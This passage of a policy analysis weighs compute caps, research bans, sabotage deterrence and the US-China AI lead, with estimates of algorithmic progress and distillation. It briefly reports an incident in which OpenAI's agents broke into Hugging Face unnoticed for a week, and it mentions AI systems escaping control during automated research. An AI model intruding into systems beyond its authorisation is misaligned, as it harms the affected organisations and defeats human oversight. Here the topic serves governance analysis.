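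That would be good enough for Amodei's kind of pacing, where a company might have to cut its research from two-thirds of its compute to a fifth, but not for MIRI's treaty. If a company with 100,000 H100s could hide 6% of them, it could use those 6,000 chips to reach 10^24 FLOP in two days.

Another proposal avoids the problem by changing the chips. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause" of about ten years, during which factories would switch from chips that can train models to inference-only chips. Wesley Holliday, one of the researchers, explains in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that these chips would restrict the operations that training requires, and that manufacturers could make them run only approved models. Inspectors would have less to monitor as the old chips wore out. But factories would need time to switch, and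 until then the world would still have all the chips that trained Astra.

All these plans assume that training is the dangerous part. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) points out that if developers have already trained a dangerous model, governments need to control how people use it instead. Scher and colleagues could treat this as a future problem because the models of August 2025 didn't seem able to contribute much to building a superintelligence. A year later, Anthropic reported that Claude was leading 26% of its research and development. Under MIRI's draft, companies could keep running such models, and inspectors would have to work out whether a million copies were answering customers or doing forbidden research. Companies already scan conversations for attempts to make biological weapons, but nobody knows how well this works. Letting foreign inspectors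 do something similar would be far more intrusive than counting chips.

### How long would a cap last?

A fixed limit on compute gets weaker as training gets more efficient. The arithmetic is the same as for small holdouts waiting for costs to fall: if the compute needed for some ability falls by a factor of *g* each year, an ability that now takes *N* FLOP will fit under a cap of *C* after

*t* = ln(*N*/*C*)/ln(*g*) years.

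Estimates of *g* vary widely. The lowest commonly used figure, 3, comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and others on the pretraining of models from 2012 to 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used a scale that combines many tests and estimated 6. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked only at models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of ability, it measured how fast the smallest training run needed to reach it had shrunk. The median was 16 times a year, and an average weighted by the author's judgement was 60.

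Take an ability that needs 10^26 FLOP today. It would come within reach of the two limits after these times:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Source | Fits under the 10^24 ban | Fits under 10^22, where nobody checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | The 2024 paper | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues (2025) | 2.6 years | 5.1 years |
| 16 times | MIRI, median | 1.7 years | 3.3 years |
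| 60 times | MIRI, weighted average | 1.1 years | 2.2 years |

Without limits on research, a cap would delay a given ability by only one to four years, while the treaty might have to last for decades. Governments could keep lowering the cap, but they would then have to find smaller and smaller groups of chips. If efficiency tripled each year, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to less than one chip after three years.

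None of these rates is very reliable. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says the error ranges of the main estimates run from about 1.1 to 300 times a year. Companies seldom reveal how much compute they used, and some models do better on tests than in real use. The newsletter's author guesses 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. At 10 times a year, the first column would be exactly two years.

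The estimates also measure how fast developers catch up with existing models. Developers can do this with fewer resources by distillation, which means training a small model on a stronger model's outputs. Nobody can copy a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet, so the resources needed for the last steps towards one might fall more slowly than the table implies. People could still copy the abilities of today's models during a halt, because they could go on using those models.

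### Why MIRI would also restrict research

A halt that covered research should slow these gains considerably, because fewer people would be looking for improvements and they would have less compute to test them. If *g* fell to 1.5, the same ability would take 11 years to fit under the ban, and at 1.2 it would take 25. Both values of *g* are invented for illustration.

The second reason matters because some improvements work only on a large scale. Researchers found that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6 times as efficient as an older design in a tiny training run and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a team from the University of Chicago reports that the biggest advances of the past needed a lot of compute to develop and test. A cap on compute would therefore hold back some research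 even without a research ban. It would do less to stop improvements in training data, which may account for much of the recent progress.

Scher and colleagues also worry that another advance like the transformer, which delivered about two years' worth of ordinary progress in a single step, could defeat the treaty without warning. They worry too that somebody might find a completely different way to build AI that needs few chips. A register of chips wouldn't reveal either development until it was too late.

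Their draft would therefore restrict research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, into training across scattered sites, and into better AI chips. Work on particular uses, such as diagnosing diseases or discovering drugs, would remain legal. Governments would forbid people to fund, publish or teach the prohibited research, and punish those who carried it out.

### What would policing research cost?

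Enforcing a halt would involve monitoring people who could do the forbidden research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions know the basics. American and Chinese officials would interview former AI researchers, keep track of where they worked, and place auditors in organisations whose work came close to the forbidden research.

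This would be a large loss of freedom. American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, but few people study that narrow subject, while machine learning is part of ordinary work in universities, hospitals and banks. A ban on publishing or teaching parts of it might also violate the First Amendment. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether the nuclear rule violates it, because the government dropped its case against a magazine that planned to explain the hydrogen bomb, the only case that might have settled the question.

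It would also be hard to tell which work the ban covered. Cleaning a hospital's records to train a diagnostic program would be permitted, while finding a generally better way to clean data might be forbidden, and the same person could do both in one afternoon. Many researchers would avoid anything doubtful, so the ban would also discourage work that it allowed.

The verification methods depend on trust, but using them might destroy that trust. A researcher is more likely to report a secret project if she can speak in private, but to prevent misconduct, the draft allows her own government to supervise her interview with foreign officials. It offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families, but they would have to get out of the country first.

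Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers but think superintelligence would concentrate power far more, perhaps in the hands of one to ten people. Their reply is strong if superintelligence is close, but if it is 30 years away, people would live under these controls for decades before the danger was near.

### Scattered sites, open models and secret projects

A cheat could try to stay under the 16-chip limit by spreading a training run over many sites. At Scher and colleagues' speeds, 16 H100s can do about 5 × 10^23 FLOP in a year, so reaching 10^26 in a year would take 200 such sites and about $100 million worth of chips. The real number would be higher, since chips at separate sites would sit idle while results travel between them. The draft counts chips that work together as one group wherever they are, so this would clearly be illegal, but satellites wouldn't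 help find it. Inspectors would have to notice that somebody had bought 3,200 chips, or hear about it from one of the people running the sites. MIRI published a separate study of this danger in April 2026.

Existing open-weight models are harder to deal with, because anyone may already have a copy. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models, open and closed, that had used more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Their proposal wouldn't recall the open ones, but would limit any further training of them to 10^23 FLOP. A group with 16 H100s could reach that limit in 73 days without having to declare its chips, so the rule would mostly restrain people who were willing to follow it. Each year without a treaty adds stronger models that nobody can recall.

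A secret government project is the most dangerous case because the government would be hiding chips from the inspectors it was supposed to help. It might disguise a data centre as an aluminium smelter, which uses a similar amount of power, so Scher and colleagues suggest inspecting every smelter. The government might also train a model in a declared data centre while pretending to serve customers. The researchers who proposed the hardwired pause argue in Mint that training a model well beyond Astra would occupy hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, so the government would have to keep up the pretence for a long time.

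Large projects also have more people who might talk. If each member independently had a 0.5% chance of informing a foreign government in a given year, a project with 500 people would have a 92% chance of exposure within a year, and one with 20 people a 10% chance. But the Soviet biological weapons programme stayed secret far longer than this arithmetic would suggest. Many of its workers knew only their own part, and they had good reason to be afraid.

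For now, a secret project big enough to overtake the most advanced AI systems would probably be found, because it would need so much compute. Detection would become less likely as efficiency gains reduced the compute needed.

### Sanctions

Detection is useful only if somebody then stops the project. Under MIRI's draft, enforcement would begin with diplomacy. An accused country would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. After that, other countries could restrict trade, freeze assets and refuse visas.

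The most useful sanction would be to bar countries outside the treaty from buying AI chips or the machines to make them, which would also give them a reason to join. This would work well against a country just starting out, but badly against one that already had what it needed. A government with 100,000 H100s could reach 10^26 FLOP in 12 days, and its chips would keep working for years after the last delivery.

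To close this gap, the draft would require a country to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large groups of chips before leaving. A government that had decided to build a superintelligence would be very unlikely to do that voluntarily. Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures, such as switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's data centres. These would act much faster than sanctions, but neither government is likely to give the other that much power over its economy, and a hacker might gain control of them.

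### Threatening to sabotage data centres

If sanctions failed, the draft would let countries use cyberattacks, seize chips or bomb data centres as a last resort. They would have to announce what they were attacking and why, limit the harm to civilians, and stop once the danger was over. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) had already proposed relying on such threats without a treaty. In it, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, argued that no great power would let a rival build a system that could dominate it or escape control. The threatened power could spy on the rival's project, secretly corrupt its training runs, attack its power supply, and finally bomb it. Since every government would expect this, none could hope to win by racing.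 They called the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and thought it largely existed already. They wanted governments to make it more stable by saying clearly what would provoke an attack and by building data centres far from cities.

The advantage is that governments wouldn't have to trust one another or agree on anything. The threat might also make inspections more attractive, since a government could show inspectors that it has nothing to bomb.

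But the comparison with nuclear weapons is weak. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of punishment after an unmistakable attack, whereas sabotage has to happen before a superintelligence exists, and nobody knows how close a project is to building one. From outside, a data centre improving its own models looks the same as one serving customers. A government might therefore attack a harmless project or wait too long to stop a dangerous one.

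Sabotage may not achieve much either. Bombing a data centre destroys chips, but the researchers keep their knowledge and may have copies of the model elsewhere. The Stuxnet computer worm wrecked many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010, yet Israel and the United States were bombing Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. The threat of sabotage also gives governments a reason to bury and scatter their data centres, which would make a halt much harder to verify. A 2025 MIRI essay discusses what would have to change before this threat met the conditions for deterrence.

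Escalation is the biggest problem. The United States might bomb a data centre in a small country without starting a larger war, but neither it nor China could count on that if it attacked the other. A promise not to retaliate would do little to restrain a country under attack, and it wouldn't bind a country that had never signed it. Each government might therefore doubt that the other would carry out a threat to attack.

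Scher and colleagues expect world leaders to run such risks once they understand the danger from superintelligence. But leaders who shared that view wouldn't want to build superintelligence. If either the United States or China didn't share that view, the other would have to threaten a nuclear power with war to stop it from building something it considered valuable.

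## Would a country that held back be overtaken?

If the United States and China can't agree on a treaty, either could still slow down alone. The usual American objection is that China would carry on and take the lead. President Trump told reporters in September 2026 that he wanted to stay ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to TechRadar's *Pacing the Frontier*. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, put America's lead at only six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. Amodei accepts part of this argument. He thinks projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead if American companies slow by more than their lead.

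The objection combines two claims, that the American lead is short and that Chinese developers would keep their present pace if American ones slowed down. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that today's gap matters less than how it would change during a slowdown. Some of China's AI capabilities are homegrown, while others depend on American chips, models or ideas.

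### How far behind is China?

Every model that has led Epoch AI's index of ability since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. As scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, such gaps are usually measured by taking a Chinese model's score and finding when the best American model had reached it. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 when it came out in December 2025. OpenAI's o3 had passed that score in April, seven and a half months earlier.

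A single comparison like this is very uncertain. Epoch's error range for DeepSeek-V3.2 runs from 141.0 to 147.2. The best score on the index rose by about 0.9 points a month between GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro, so the error range covers about seven months of progress. An average over many models is more reliable, but it won't remove an error that affects most Chinese models in the same way.

Public tests may make Chinese models look closer to American ones than they are. Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found that Chinese models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't see (Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*). He thinks Chinese companies may be training for the public tests without meaning to. But the UK's AI Security Institute reported in summer 2026 that the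 best Chinese open-weight models matched American models only four to seven months older, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. For most of 2025, the institute had put the gap at six to ten months.

By late November the gap seemed to be growing again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on an index that combines many tests, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading Chinese model, scored 47. It suggests that the gap could reach nine months.

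In December 2026, ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, also estimated the American lead at nine months, but for a different reason. It added two months to Epoch's average because Epoch dates models by their public release, and American companies often use their best models internally for months first, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. Nine months is a reasonable working figure, though the evidence would also fit a lead several months shorter.

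### What is 16 times the computing power worth?

The leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power for AI as the leading Chinese ones, counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad, according to an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think-tank, reported by ChinaTalk. Based on how models have improved with more computing power in the past, the Institute calculates that this advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months.

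On the simplest reading, each doubling of the advantage is worth the same amount of time. Sixteen is four doublings, so each is worth 3.25 months (13/4). An advantage of *R* times would then give a lead of

3.25 × log₂(*R*) months.

This rule roughly shows how various policies would change the lead. The rows on rented and smuggled chips use the Institute's estimates that nearly a quarter of China's computing supply is rented abroad and another fifth comes from smuggled chips, as reported in Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*.

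| Change | Effect on the American lead |
|---|---|
| US companies use 2% of their compute to comply with safety rules | 3 days shorter |
| US companies halve the compute they use for research | 3.25 months shorter |
| US companies cut research from two-thirds of their compute to a fifth | 5.6 months shorter |
| China loses its rented compute | 1.3 months longer |
| China loses its rented and smuggled compute | 2.8 months longer |

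The first row supports Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, which calls rules on disclosure, testing and whistleblowers "relatively cheap asks". Even the deep cut in the third row, the kind pacing might require, would leave more than three months of a nine-month lead. But these figures hold only if American computing power keeps growing as fast as China's after the cut. If a cap stopped that growth, the United States would lose more ground every year.

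The rule depends on estimates that may be wrong. The AI Futures Project started from a much smaller American advantage in compute, fivefold, and expected a lead of three to six months. The fivefold figure compares the two countries, whose chips are divided among many companies and uses, while the Institute's figure compares the leading AI companies. Past gains from compute may also be a poor guide to future ones.

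### How much does China gain by copying?

Compute alone should give the United States a lead of 13 months, but Epoch finds only seven. The Institute attributes the difference mainly to distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs. It estimates that distillation lets Chinese companies make up about 6.5 months, half of the 13. 80,000 Hours compares this to giving them four times as many chips, which agrees with the rule above, since two doublings are worth 6.5 months.

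Distillation is a normal technique. CNAS (2026), another think-tank, points out that companies use it to make smaller versions of their own models, and that OpenAI offers its customers tools for it. The dispute is about companies that distil other companies' models on a huge scale without permission. In September, Anthropic reported nearly 200 million suspicious exchanges with Claude, which it attributed to Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) and other Chinese developers.

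Copying a rival's AI models is likely to produce large gains. American companies now spend more than half their computing power on reinforcement learning and related trial-and-error methods, and a rival can learn from the results without repeating the failed attempts. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes an experiment in which DeepSeek raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8% by training it on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's own best model.

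But DeepSeek owned both models in that experiment and could see all of the teacher's reasoning. The Institute relied partly on such evidence because there is little else. Its estimate fits the observed lag well, and Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft also thinks the gap could almost double without distillation. Neither point is independent proof, since the Institute and Khan could both be attributing to distillation what Chinese companies achieved in other ways.

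American security agencies are less cautious. The NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) calls distillation the core of six Chinese developers' strategy. But Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes the effect of the campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February as "very mixed". Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance and credits changes to the model's design.

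Better evidence may come in 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide more of their models' reasoning and block suspicious users, and Anthropic says early results suggest that this has cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. If distillation matters as much as the Institute thinks and these defences hold, the gap should grow towards 13 months. But they may not hold, because resellers in China provide access to Claude through foreign proxies, and users can still see a model's actions in a programming task when its reasoning is hidden. ChinaTalk thinks China has copied most, and come closest to the United States, in programming.

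### How long would a lead last?

Suppose the United States starts with a lead of *L* months, measured in progress at its normal speed. It slows to a fraction *u* of that speed, while China advances at a fraction *c*. China then catches up after

*T* = *L*/(*c* − *u*) months,

or never, if it is no faster than the United States.

If the United States has a nine-month lead and slows to half speed while China continues at full speed, the lead lasts 18 months. In that time the United States makes nine months' worth of progress, so it gains nine extra months for safety research. If China slows to three-quarters speed because it has less to copy, the lead lasts 36 months and the United States gains 18 extra months. The table gives the results for other leads, with the United States always at half speed.

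| Lead at the start | China at full speed: lead lasts | Extra time gained | China at three-quarters: lead lasts | Extra time gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8 months | 4 months | 16 months | 8 months |
| 7 months | 14 months | 7 months | 28 months | 14 months |
| 9 months | 18 months | 9 months | 36 months | 18 months |
| 13 months | 26 months | 13 months | 52 months | 26 months |

If China keeps going at full speed, the United States can gain only as much extra time as its lead, however it spreads its slowdown. Amodei's limit is therefore right on that assumption, but nine months is less than the extra year or two he hopes for. If China slowed to three-quarters of full speed, the United States could gain a year and a half. Lifland thinks safety research needs many years, and no lead in the table would provide that without China's agreement.

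Three-quarters is a realistic figure if the Institute is right about distillation. Suppose Chinese research alone would leave China 13 months behind, and copying halves that gap to 6.5 months. Copying can bring China close to the United States but can't put it ahead. If the United States went to half speed, Chinese research would need 26 months (13/0.5) to catch up. In that time China would make 19.5 months' worth of progress, 6.5 to close the remaining gap and 13 to match American progress over the same period. That is an average of three-quarters of its normal speed. If copying contributed nothing, China would not slow at all.

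Distillation is only part of this effect, which ChinaTalk prefers to call "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. A company that is months behind can buy last year's training data cheaply and avoid methods that have already failed elsewhere. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, with limited information about it. These savings shrink as a follower approaches the leader.

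Some Chinese executives have the same worry. Zhang Yiming, ByteDance's founder, barred its AI researchers from distilling other companies' models. According to LatePost, a Chinese outlet cited in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he thought copying Claude could close the gap but would make it hard to overtake Claude.

### Delaying releases instead

A rule that made American companies hold each new model back for longer would affect China differently from one that slowed research, because American companies would keep improving their models internally while Chinese ones waited to copy them. ChinaTalk argues that if copying saves Chinese companies about six months and American companies delay their releases by six more, the balance might hardly change, and America's true lead might even grow.

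The lead would *look* much smaller, though. Suppose China is nine months behind the best American models, including unreleased ones, and seven months behind the best public ones. An extra six-month delay before release would at first reduce the public gap to one month, even though China had not advanced any faster. A president who watched public rankings might then abandon the rule just as it began to work.

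A release delay also does little to reduce dangers inside the companies, such as the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in. A long delay could widen the gap between the AI that companies have and the AI that the public can use, without slowing development.

### Could new chip controls keep the lead?

The United States is already trying to widen the gap. Since 2022 it has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in other countries. According to 80,000 Hours, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in 2025 with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. They planned to train a model there and fly home with it.

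A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for many overseas computing arrangements. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that some existing providers must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, and Z.ai is already behind schedule with GLM-5.5. A source in that article blamed Z.ai's delay partly on better defences against distillation.

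Those reports support the view that China's speed depends partly on the United States. But they come mostly from unnamed sources, and Chinese companies may be able to get around the rule. They might rent computing in Japan or Kazakhstan through middlemen, and the big ones are believed to have stockpiled Nvidia chips. The rule also hurts smaller companies most, so it could leave Alibaba and ByteDance with a larger share of China's talent.

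The longer-term question is how well China's own chips will perform. DeepSeek and Z.ai have been working with Huawei, and Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 would be "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese systems can handle long training runs. Memory is one bottleneck. CXMT, a Chinese manufacturer, has begun making a type of fast memory that South Korean companies began shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable.

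If controls work well in 2027 and fail in 2030, a slowdown soon is safer than a later one, and the United States can't rely on a nine-month lead to last through a slowdown of many years.

### Three ways the calculation could fail

Chinese researchers might find a much better way to train models. They have already made important advances in efficiency, including a method from DeepSeek that reduces the memory a model needs while it runs. A similar discovery could let China continue at full speed without American advances to copy, or even overtake the United States. Anson Ho of Epoch AI sees little reason to expect companies with fewer chips to discover more, since they can run fewer experiments. American companies also adopt Chinese discoveries. But strict limits on the best American researchers would make the comparison less favourable to the United States.

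A spy who copied the weights of the best American model could end the lead at once, because China would gain the model's abilities without the time or chips needed to train it. A slower pace gives companies more time to improve security, which was one of Anthropic's reasons for delaying its next model. Delaying only the release would be riskier because the unreleased model would be further ahead and more worth stealing.

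The most serious possibility is that AI greatly speeds up AI research. Suppose the United States slowed to half speed while China doubled its speed by automating research. A nine-month American lead would last only six months (9/(2 − 0.5)). If progress kept accelerating, the first country to automate research fully might soon be years ahead.

China would need a good enough model for this, and enough chips to run thousands of copies of it. Chinese companies would find it harder than American ones, because they have a sixteenth of the computing power. They also might not be able to control the systems they were running. The danger is still a strong reason not to let the American lead shrink to almost nothing, and a reason to watch how much Chinese research is automated as well as how Chinese models score on benchmarks.

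### Is any lead big enough?

Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that people in Washington told her the United States could slow down once it was further ahead. When she asked how far, nobody had a clear answer. She suspects that no lead would satisfy them, because whatever a new ranking shows, they can point to some other Chinese advantage.

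She thinks people exaggerate several of these advantages. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it lacks the advanced chips to turn that power into useful computing. It trains many excellent researchers, but of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese companies don't have a vast private supply of training text, since much of the best material is on the internet everyone uses.

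Sacks's own record suggests that Washington has not tried to protect every month of its lead. 80,000 Hours points out that he pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales, and in January 2026 the United States approved the sale of one of Nvidia's better chips to China. By the rule above, letting Chinese companies rent computing power abroad shortened the lead by more than a month, far more than most proposed safety rules would.

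A government that wanted to use its lead for safety could decide in advance how large a lead to keep. For example, it might slow down while the lead was above six months and speed up if the lead fell below that. Because estimates of the lead differ by several months, the government would also have to decide beforehand how to measure it, ideally with private tests.

### What Washington and Beijing say

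Beijing dismissed the American calls for pacing in September as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", TechRadar reports. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that confrontation and malicious competition would "only disrupt the process of global AI governance". Amodei's essay had given him something to object to, because it called for restraint while also warning about a Chinese lead and supporting chip controls.

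China also rejects the distillation accusations and has threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tries to hold back Chinese AI, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026). *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), an article from Fudan University, complains that American companies are presenting a widely accepted technique as theft and a threat to national security.

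These complaints show a conflict between slowing down alone and slowing down by agreement. Chip controls and defences against copying give the United States more room to slow down alone, but they make an agreement harder because Beijing sees them as an attempt to keep China behind. Anthropic wants both measures to secure "a commanding lead by 2028". China has little reason to accept a limit that would make such a lead permanent.

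Official Chinese plans give some reason to doubt that Beijing is racing for AGI in the way Washington fears. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told Congress in April that national programmes such as "AI Plus" aim to bring AI into factories, hospitals and government services. Chinese companies may be more ambitious. DeepSeek's founder, for example, has set out to build AGI.

The two governments have at least agreed to talk. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios and Reuters. China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement.

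Neither arrangement limits what anyone may build, but the incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese power company instead of Hugging Face, the Chinese government might have assumed the American government was responsible until OpenAI noticed the break-in a week later.

### What would show that agreement is possible?

A government that intended to race would still attend meetings and make statements, because these require little sacrifice. The best evidence of restraint is conduct that a government intending to race would avoid. China's recent delays aren't such evidence, because its companies appear to be short of chips and data rather than holding back by choice.

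China will soon face a better test. Z.ai's co-founder has predicted a Chinese model as capable as Claude Mythos by the end of 2026. In *China's Mythos Moment*, Irene Zhang asks whether Xi would license such a model, lock it down or "let it rip". If Beijing stopped a company from publishing the weights, it would give up some foreign influence and commercial success to reduce the risk of misuse. Outsiders still wouldn't know whether the state was keeping the model for its own hackers.

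A good sign from the United States would be a legal limit on its own companies while they were clearly ahead. It could also pay for the tools that an agreement would need. The Institute for Progress's *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* proposes prizes for verification technology and a data centre built so that outsiders can check everything it does. It would be even more convincing if the United States invited Chinese engineers to try to get around the data centre's monitoring.

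Both governments could show good faith in smaller ways:

- They could report a serious incident involving one of their own systems before the other side discovered it.
- They could let specialists from both countries run the same safety tests on a model from each.
- They could agree on one narrow prohibition, such as letting AI build its successor without human review, and exchange evidence that their companies were obeying it.
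- They could keep the dialogue going through a dispute over chips or Taiwan.

But if the United States demanded that China stop first, or if China used the dialogue only to seek relief from chip controls, that government would probably be trying to improve its position in the race. The same would be true if either government refused to discuss verification at all, because each knows the other won't rely on a promise it can't check.
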